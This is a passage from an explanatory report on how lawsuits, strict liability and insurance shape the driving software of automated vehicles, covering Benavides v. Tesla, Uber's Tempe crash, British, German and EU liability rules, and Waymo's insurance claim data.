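| Losses that the gentler merge prevents | $20 million | 10 cents |
| Cost of the gentler merge in delay | $12 million | 6 cents |
| Losses that the company expects to pay for | $8 million | 4 cents |

By Hand's test the company should adopt the gentler merge, because it costs $12 million and prevents $20 million in losses. But the company expects to pay for only $8 million of those losses, so it keeps the riskier merge, and other people bear the remaining $12 million. It would switch only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the losses.

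If engineers tune the planner to minimize the company's own expected costs, it will score the riskier merge higher, even if nobody at the company has decided that injuries are acceptable. Recalls, lost permits and bad publicity can counter this incentive. For Cruise, losing its California permit mattered far more than its fines.

### Why companies pay for only part of the harm

Many claims settle before trial. A settlement pays the victim sooner and with more certainty, but often pays less than a jury might award. A confidential settlement also keeps the evidence from later plaintiffs. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui count at least four lawsuits over Tesla's driver assistance that the company settled before trial and two that it won.

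Arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial, also limits how much one case can help others. Ride-hailing companies commonly require passengers to accept it in their terms of service, but a pedestrian who has never used the app has not agreed to those terms. In an arbitration where no jury saw the evidence, Tesla buyer Marc Dobin won a $10,600 refund because Tesla had not delivered the driving features he paid for.

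Some victims can't prove what caused the crash, because the company usually holds the vehicle data and an expert who can interpret it is expensive. Even with the data, a plaintiff must show that different software would probably have prevented the injury. If a human driver was also careless, the company may owe only a share of the damages.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case illustrates most of these obstacles. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon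 Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it never sounded a warning or applied its emergency brakes. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. A car travelling at 62 mph covers 1,000 feet in about 11 seconds.

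Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla's strategy in such cases has been to blame the driver. This worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. In this case, the victims were bystanders who had not chosen the car or its software.

The plaintiffs' lawyers focused on where Tesla let people use Autopilot. The owner's manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on for a two-lane rural road with cross traffic. The car could already identify the type of road from its location. At least two other makers restricted their systems to suitable roads in 2019, and the NTSB had recommended such limits.

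The lawyers also criticized how Tesla dealt with inattentive drivers. After repeated warnings, a driver received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver next shifted into park. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months and took an average of 2.5 minutes to get Autopilot working again. He had already received one on the drive that ended in the crash. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineer, argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the collision. Tesla replied that earlier suspensions would have changed the pattern of later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that evening. Judge Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury, because an expert must use reliable methods but need not be certain.

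The claim most relevant to a planner's decisions was that the car should have warned McGee or braked for what it had detected. Tesla's expert ran tests to show that no manufacturer's system could reliably have done so in 2019. Judge Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, but admitted his night tests, in which cars drove at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked Tahoe.

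She also dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Under Florida law, only a person who relied on the statement can bring this claim, and Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. A bystander therefore can't sue on this basis over advertising that misled the driver who hit them.

### The missing crash data

Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data from its cameras and other sensors. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla answered that it had never received the complete package. In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They then hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report that he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla's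 servers had received it.

A video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer used the video to argue that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time, and the plaintiffs' lawyer used it to argue that the car had detected the danger and given no warning.

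At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds and needs about 160 feet to stop under hard braking. An automatic response at that distance would have had to begin almost instantly to prevent the collision, though a slower one could still have reduced the impact. The plaintiffs also said other data would show the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left ample room to stop.

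In April 2025, Judge Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it without a trial. She found in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had hidden or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

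Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That conflicts with the April order and probably refers to another case. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, reported that a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla that October in a separate fatal crash suit, after the company repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing and then delivered them in a nearly useless format.

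The family sued Tesla in April 2021 and waited more than three years for the most important data. The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without it and got it only because the police still had the car's computers.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement.

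Even after losing at trial, Tesla would have owed only a third of the harm without punitive damages, less than the 40% in the merge example. Punitive damages raised that to about 1.9 times the harm. Some economists defend punitive damages as a way to make up for harm that companies would otherwise not pay for. A company that pays for only 40% of the harm it causes would have to pay two and a half times as much in the cases it loses to bear the full cost. Juries do not make this calculation, so their awards can be well above or below that amount.

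Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those states asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The original $200 million is only about one and a half times the full $129 million loss, so applying the same cap to the full loss would avoid that $72 million reduction.

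Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The driver's greater responsibility is a good reason for Tesla to pay the smaller share of compensation, but it doesn't settle whether Tesla's own conduct was reckless. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had been warned about the use of its system on unsuitable roads and could have prevented that use but did not.

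Another Florida case gives Tesla a better argument. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot, which it called "state-of-the-art". Judge Bloom distinguished that case because its record apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and that other makers had avoided it. The court hearing the Benavides appeal may disagree about how much that evidence matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision had been publicly reported by early December.

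### Handing back control, and blame

A company that sells driver assistance pays less when the driver takes more of the blame, so it has a financial reason to make the driver formally responsible and to return control when the software fails. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash and showed a visual alert. Nothing in Judge Bloom's account suggests Tesla designed it to do so for legal reasons, but the driver was reaching for the floor and could not have used the alert. If courts excused companies whenever the software disengaged before impact, a system that disengaged early could cost a company less than one that braked.

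A death in Tempe, Arizona, showed how far responsibility can shift to a human. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road, but the police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, for example as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The delay traded some safety for smoother driving, and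 the safety driver was there to cover the risk.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its employee the way the Miami jury did between Tesla and McGee.

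A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim, and it is much easier to prove that a person watched a phone than that a company's engineers were criminally careless. Vasquez, the safety driver, failed at her job, but prosecuting her gave Uber no direct reason to shorten the delay.

A driverless car has no driver to blame, but a company might still blame a remote assistant, such as the one in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work, so blaming the assistant would not help a company much in a civil case unless the assistant worked for a contractor.

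### Holding the software to a driver's duty

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver", a legal fiction like treating a company as a person. Courts could then find that the software had driven negligently, and the manufacturer would be liable. The category would also leave decisions about fault to the states, which have always regulated drivers, rather than the federal government, which regulates equipment.

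In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen define a computer driver as negligent if it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. They also set out how to judge contributory negligence when control passes to a human, so that a late handover does not necessarily shift all the blame to that person.

In the left-turn case, this would make the rider's claim far simpler. A jury would decide whether an attentive person would have turned in front of the motorcycle, which jurors know enough about driving to judge. The rider would not need to examine the planner's weights or propose an alternative design. This is a major advantage with learned planners, because nobody would have to explain why the network produced that turn.

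One objection to a human standard is that it can be too low. A car with lidar may detect a pedestrian in darkness when no human could, and a jury that compares it with a human driver would excuse it for not braking. Developers object that the standard is too strict, because a fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers will still make some mistakes that no attentive person would make, and the company would pay for each of them. But a human driver with 30 safe years is also liable for one careless turn, and it is hard to see why a company should be treated more leniently.

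In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed product liability rules that are more favourable to makers. All cars with the same software share, in effect, one driver, so he would judge the design by the performance of the whole fleet. If tests before sale showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, and the maker warned buyers about the remaining risk, the design would not be defective merely because a properly working car crashed. Makers would know the safety standard in advance, and courts would not have to decide after each crash how the software should have been designed.

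In the left-turn case, however, Geistfeld's approach could leave the rider without compensation, because a fleet might be twice as safe overall and still accept dangerously short gaps at junctions. Avoiding this would require separate tests for left turns, school buses and other known hazards.

In 2019, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin doubted that product defect law would work for highly automated cars. They expected disputes over software design to become too complex and costly, and preferred a no-fault scheme in which manufacturers would compensate injured people.

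### Claims against driverless fleets

Lawsuits against driverless fleets have so far produced much less public evidence than those over Tesla's driver assistance. In June 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo over the San Francisco crash in which she hit the opening door of one Waymo and then struck another. She alleged that the first car had stopped illegally and that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. The passenger opened the door, but the planner chose where to stop, so the claim could make Waymo pay damages for a practice that otherwise costs it about $115 a ticket.

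The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car in 2023 settled with the company for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. That was several times what Cruise paid in fines over the crash, but no court decided whether its software was defective. As of early December 2026, no verdict comparable to the one in Miami had been publicly reported against a driverless fleet.

In August 2025, Tesla shareholders in Texas also sued, alleging that the company had defrauded them in promoting its autonomous driving technology. Such a suit may make a company more careful about its promises, but it gives the company no reason to change how its planning software responds to other vehicles, such as motorcycles.

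### Has a lawsuit changed driving software?

The one-week suspension that Moore recommended is the best candidate for a change prompted by litigation. Judge Bloom noted that Tesla had since introduced such a policy, which undermined its argument that there was no evidence suspensions change behaviour. The *Benavides* suit was under way in 2023, but NHTSA was also pressing Tesla, which led to the recall of about two million cars over driver attention that December. The plaintiffs themselves argued that Tesla had put off a repair until the recall forced it to act. The policy also came before the $243 million verdict, so the verdict can't have caused it. A suspension changes who may use the software and when, but not how the software steers or brakes.

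Uber removed the software's one-second delay after Herzberg's death in Tempe, but by then it had suspended testing and the NTSB was investigating. The lawsuit settled in under two weeks, so it could have had little to do with the change.

No public case clearly links a verdict or settlement to a change in how a planner weighs risk. This is weak evidence that no such link exists, because companies rarely explain why they changed a planner's weights and many settlements are secret. Don Slavik, a lawyer with several cases pending against Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui after the Miami verdict that he expected it to take "additional verdicts" before Tesla changed its practices.

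The hacker in the case said Tesla was tightening access to crash data. After a similar accident today, he said, "I won't be able to extract the data". If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend even more on what the company says it can find.

### Does liability delay safer cars?

The Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had sold the Model S without driver assistance, even though such features could save thousands of lives. Some of the precautions the plaintiffs wanted also create risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber also worries about hindsight, because jurors in 2025 may regard a feature that was rare in 2019 as obvious.

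This argument rests on a real imbalance, since a company pays for some of the injuries its software causes but gets no payment from the people it saves. If a new system prevented ten deaths and caused one, liability for that one death could delay its release, and no one would sue over the ten deaths it would have prevented.

The Florida case is a poor example of the problem, though. Tesla could have kept selling Autopilot while restricting it to the roads named in its own manual, as other makers had already done with their systems. The verdict also did not visibly slow Tesla, which in 2026 still planned to deploy a robotaxi without conventional controls.

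Too much liability can also make planners worse. In the merge example, suppose the gentler merge caused delays costing $25 million and prevented $20 million of harm, but the company expected unpredictable juries to make it pay $30 million for that harm. It would adopt the gentler merge even though the delays cost more than the injuries prevented. Many such choices could produce cars that hesitate and block traffic.

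Tesla's lobbyists and allies have sought limits in the legislature as well as in court. Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

The cap that the three states want would still leave Tesla paying about $170 million, or 1.3 times the harm in this crash. Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on how often victims win such a verdict. With the cap, the company in the original merge example would choose the gentler merge only if at least about 45% of its losses ended in such a verdict, assuming it paid nothing for the rest. Without the cap, the threshold would be about 32%.

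## Strict liability and insurance

The motorcyclist in the left-turn example had to prove that the robotaxi's developer was careless or that its design was defective. Under strict liability, the person or company named by law must pay for the harm even if they were careful, which spares the victim the hardest part of a lawsuit. But the first to pay is often an insurer or an owner who can't change how the car drives, so the developer has a financial reason to improve the software only if the developer eventually bears the cost.

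### Britain: the insurer pays first

Traditional motor insurance covers damage that a driver causes through fault, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains, but a self-driving car has no such driver. Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* closes this gap. If an insured automated vehicle causes damage in an accident while driving itself, "the insurer is liable for that damage". The victim must show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that it drove badly. The car's occupants can claim too. An insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and can refuse to pay a policyholder who altered the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

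After paying, the insurer has two years to recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. To do so, it generally has to prove negligence or a defect. The case against the developer is still hard to prove, but the insurer now brings it instead of the victim, and the insurer has lawyers, engineers and records of many crashes.

Even so, the insurer may decide not to pursue a claim. If an expert examination of the planner costs £100,000 and each claim is worth £15,000, the insurer would need at least seven similar crashes to recover that cost, even if it were certain to win. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills pointed out that the Act has no rules on recording vehicle data or giving others access to it, although this data is likely to be critical for establishing the cause of a crash. An insurer without the data can raise premiums instead, which makes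 car owners pay for the software's mistakes.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds duties and penalties that apply whether or not anyone makes a claim. Once it is fully in force, the company authorised to answer for a vehicle must keep it driving safely and legally. Regulators will be able to order that company to correct a problem, make amends to people affected or pay a penalty. It will be a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, and a more serious crime in some cases involving death or serious injury. Managers can also be prosecuted. These offences fit the Cruise case well, because Cruise staff knew a car had dragged a pedestrian and didn't tell officials.

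### Germany: the keeper pays

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries and damage that arise from its operation. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, usually the owner. The only general defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. A software error would not qualify. The victim can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

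For crashes caused by automated driving, the law caps this liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the limits for conventional cars. To recover more, a victim must prove fault or bring a product liability claim.

German keeper liability long predates automated driving, so it needed little change. A private owner who pays victims through an insurer can't retrain the car's planning software. But when a robotaxi developer is the keeper of its own fleet, the company liable to the victim also writes the software, so nobody has to bring a recovery claim against the developer.

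### The new European product rules

The EU's new product liability law makes manufacturers directly liable for damage caused by defective products. It will cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 law it replaces covered software. The new law counts software as a product, so a developer can be liable as a manufacturer whether it sells its software separately or supplies it for another company's car.

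Victims must prove a defect, their damage and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has separate articles on disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof, which matter most for planning software trained with machine learning.

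A hypothetical crash in Munich shows how the rules would work. A taxi company puts a robotaxi into service in January 2027, and a separate developer supplies and updates its software. In May an update changes how the car predicts the movements of trams. The car stops behind a tram that is letting passengers off. Its software then classifies the car as blocking the tram, and the car drives on and hits a woman who has just stepped off.

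The taxi company's insurer pays the claimant, because the company is the vehicle's keeper. The insurer then takes over the claimant's rights and seeks to recover the money from the developer. Under the old rules, the developer could have argued that the defect didn't exist when the car went into service. That defence now fails if the defect came from an update within the developer's control. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a maker can also be liable for a missing safety update while it controls the software. The new rules therefore settle which date to use when judging software that changes after the sale, a question Florida's courts still face.

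Next, the insurer asks the court for evidence. If the insurer presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. Here, that might include the car's planned path, its predictions about the tram, and any tests comparing the old and new software.

The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

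- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
- The insurer shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The insurer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The insurer then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. With a learned planner, for example, the insurer might show that cars waited properly behind trams before the update but not after it, without explaining what changed inside the network. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

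The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak, because simulating a stopped tram with both versions of the software could have revealed the defect. As in the United States, a later correction doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

These rules would have helped the Florida plaintiffs in their dispute over Tesla's crash data, but perhaps less than they seem to. Tesla said it had never received the complete data, and a court that believed this could not have presumed a defect on the ground that Tesla refused to disclose it.

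The Directive has other gaps. It compensates people rather than companies, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the owner of a damaged delivery van would need another legal basis for a claim. The start date may also cause disputes. If a 2025 car and a 2027 car crash because of the same update, the new rules clearly cover only the 2027 car. The owner of the older car could argue that the update is itself a new product, and courts would have to decide.

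### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them.

| Latest reported position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026), Germany (October 2026) |
| Draft law, mid-2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
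| No government bill in parliament, 4 December 2026 | Austria |

The law firm Reed Smith reported the first three adoptions and listed the drafts. An overview by Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, confirms the three adoptions. Some countries with drafts may have passed them since. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the law had passed. Januschewsky reports that Austria's consultation did not end until 12 November.

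In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Even countries that pass laws on time may apply the presumptions differently, because the terms "likely" and "excessive difficulties" leave judges a good deal of discretion. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

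The United Kingdom will have two liability systems for automated vehicles. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must implement the Directive even though it is outside the EU. But the insurer-first rule applies only in Great Britain, according to the legal scholar Goudkamp. Someone hit by an automated car in Belfast would therefore have stronger rights against its developer than someone in Glasgow, but would get no automatic payment from the insurer.

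### What Waymo's insurance claims show

Insurers can put pressure on developers before a crash by charging more for dangerous software. To set those prices, they need to know how often the software causes losses. The best public evidence comes from two studies of Waymo by employees of the company and of Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Both studies counted third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the policy demands payment for damage or injury.

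The first study covered 3.8 million miles without a human driver. Insurance Journal reported 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The comparison group was private passenger cars from 2016 to 2021, with more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, adjusted for ZIP code.

The second study, published in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026) summarises its results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

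| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 9 | 2 |
| Reduction against all human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction against recent cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

Based on these percentages, human drivers would have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. The difference is far too large to be chance, but with only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%.

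Waymo supplied the driving record and helped to analyse it, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence. Its involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in estimating losses correctly. Insurance records also usually locate a private car by where its owner lives, while a robotaxi's crashes happen wherever it drives.

Jang still relied on the second study in June 2026, four months after Waymo had passed 200 million miles. At the study's claim rate, that distance would have produced about 87 claims, enough to compare cities or types of road. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found that Waymo had lower crash rates, according to Jergler (2026) in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports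 that the insurers' association NAMIC also wants data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

Cars that crash less can still be expensive to insure in the United States. A leading underwriter warned in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. Tesla's share of the compensation in the Florida case was $42.6 million, and one award of that size would cost 21 cents a mile if spread over 200 million miles.

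### Putting a price on a software version

An insurer that wants to price a software version has to estimate how many claims it will cause per mile and how much each will cost. A new version has little history, so the insurer blends its record with a broader average. Actuaries call this credibility weighting. If $\lambda_{\text{own}}$ is the version's own claim rate and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the average, the estimate is

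$$\hat\lambda=Z\,\lambda_{\text{own}}+(1-Z)\,\lambda_{\text{all}},\qquad Z=\frac{w}{w+K}.$$

Here $w$ is the amount of driving in the version's own record. $K$ is large when chance explains most of the differences between records, and small when differences in underlying risk explain most of them. The weight $Z$ rises towards 1 as the version accumulates miles.

Jang applied the method to cities, using 648 Waymo crashes from NHTSA's public reports and an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, against an average of 5.59. Jang gave Phoenix's own rate a weight of 0.455 and the average the remaining weight, which produced an estimate of 4.37. Austin's rate, based on only 7 million miles, received a weight of 0.115. The data cover reported crashes regardless of fault, which are more than ten times as common as liability claims.

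Setting premiums by software version is much harder than setting them by city. The public reports distinguish only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The release that introduced the school bus fault and the one that corrected it are almost certainly reported as that same version. An insurer would need to know which release each car was running on every mile, the type of road, and the final cost of each claim.

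Jang's forecasts for new cities show how much the software version can matter. The forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a range of 0.14 to 8.28, which is too wide to set a price. The central figure also looks too low, because Boston is most similar to San Francisco in the model, and San Francisco's rate was 6.98. The forecasting formula leaves out the software version, and adding Jang's estimate for the main version would multiply the forecast by about six, to roughly 7. But nobody can tell how much of that factor reflects the software, because almost all the crashes fall under one version label.

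Even with private data, claims arrive too slowly to expose most bad updates. At 2 million miles a week and the claim rate in the second Swiss Re study, a version in use for eight weeks would produce about seven claims. If an update made the cars 50% more dangerous, the insurer would expect about ten, but a version no worse than before would produce ten or more about one time in six by chance. The software with the school bus fault was in wide use for about that long and caused no known injuries, so the fault would probably not have raised the premium.

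An insurer could instead base its price on risky driving that hasn't yet caused a loss. It could ask for the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses, and charge more, or exclude school hours from coverage, until that number fell. It would have to estimate how many passes lead to an injury, and it would need a contract that entitled it to the data. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the insurer charges by the mile. A flat price per mile gives the company a reason to drive less, but it doesn't reward careful driving unless the price also depends on how the vehicles drive.

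### When the developer owns the fleet

A robotaxi company can own its cars, operate them and write their software. If it also insures itself, it pays for each loss directly, and no insurer averages its record with other companies'. It has all the data needed to link a loss to a software release. This arrangement gives a developer the strongest financial reason to correct its planner, but it removes an outside insurer that might have questioned a new version before agreeing to cover it. The victim must also negotiate with the company that holds the evidence.

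Many companies will pay smaller losses themselves and buy insurance for larger ones. Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners in September 2026 to prepare for its European service, starting in Germany. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that the partnership covers fleet insurance, product liability, claims handling and safety research. Allianz could use the claims to press for safer driving, but that depends on what data Waymo shares and whether the premium changes with the software.

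### Does the developer count all the harm?

Economists' main argument for strict liability is that a company will take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents, because the company pays for that harm whether or not it was negligent. The fleet operator with the riskier merge would then choose the gentler one. Hand's negligence test favours the same choice, but someone would first have to prove in court what the precaution cost and what harm it would have prevented.

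Strict liability also affects how much a fleet drives. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that under a negligence rule, a careful company does not pay for the accidents it still causes, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether to run more trips. Under strict liability it does pay for them, so an empty robotaxi that circles the block while it waits for a passenger adds to the injury compensation the company can expect to pay.

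Averaged premiums can undo much of this effect. The gentler merge costs 6 cents a mile in delay and prevents 10 cents a mile in losses. If the insurer bases 46% of the premium on the company's own record, roughly the weight given to the Phoenix record, the premium falls by only 4.6 cents a mile. That is less than the delay costs, so the company keeps the riskier merge. It would switch only if its own record counted for more than 60% of the premium. A large company's fleet-wide record should get more weight than its record in one city, so this problem is worst for small fleets and new software.

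Liability caps matter most in rare disasters. If a robotaxi forces a coach off the road and causes €30 million in injuries, German keeper liability covers only a third. A company that relied on the capped figure would give too little weight to the worst crashes. The new Directive has no such cap, so victims could recover the rest under it, but only if they prove a defect.

Insurers can take a long time to recover money from a developer, which may have replaced the software long before the bill arrives. The bill can still affect the budget for testing the next version, but it comes too late to prompt the original repair. If a private owner's insurer pays first and never sues the developer, the developer receives no bill.

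Some harm never becomes a claim under any of these regimes. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance for three minutes may leave a patient worse off without anyone being able to prove it. The developer would then bear no liability cost for the delay, even if it paid every valid claim in full.

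## Would ordinary oversight find a dangerous optimisation early?

Liability and insurance respond to harm that somebody can prove. An optimist may answer that dangerous driving comes to light much earlier, because robotaxis drive in full view of police officers, passengers and bystanders with phones. For that to protect people in time, five things have to be true of the same behaviour:

1. Other people can see that the driving is dangerous.
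2. Someone who sees it reports it.
3. The company can find the cause.
4. Law and reputation make a correction worth its cost.
5. The correction works.

Oversight may often fail even if each of these five conditions is likely to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, oversight would correct the behaviour only 59% of the time.

Waymo argues that its cars drive so far that they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled such situations badly. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told the trade site Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a single viral video. Senators Markey and Blumenthal disagree that such data exist for most companies. In a letter that Markey's office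 published in June 2026, they told NHTSA that its reporting system does not allow continuous oversight, and they cited a Bloomberg article by David Zipper headlined "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers". Both sides argue mainly about crash rates, which are a poor way to tell whether a fleet has one particular dangerous behaviour.

### What a fleet's mileage can show

A violation that occurs once every 100,000 miles would occur about once in eight years for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year. It would occur 20 times a week in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025. By spring 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, at which the same violation would occur more than 40 times a week.

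Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety statistically in terms of deaths and injuries. They therefore concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before a public launch.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that nobody dies. If deaths occur at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. That chance falls to 5% when

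$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

By the rule of three, if a fleet drives $m$ miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below $3/m$ per mile. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), 1.10 people died per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. With a more lenient benchmark of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need about 240 million.

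By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the required distance. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 430 million miles. The California State Assembly paper of June 2026 counted two deaths in the crashes that automated vehicle companies had reported since 2021. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful test of fatal crashes.

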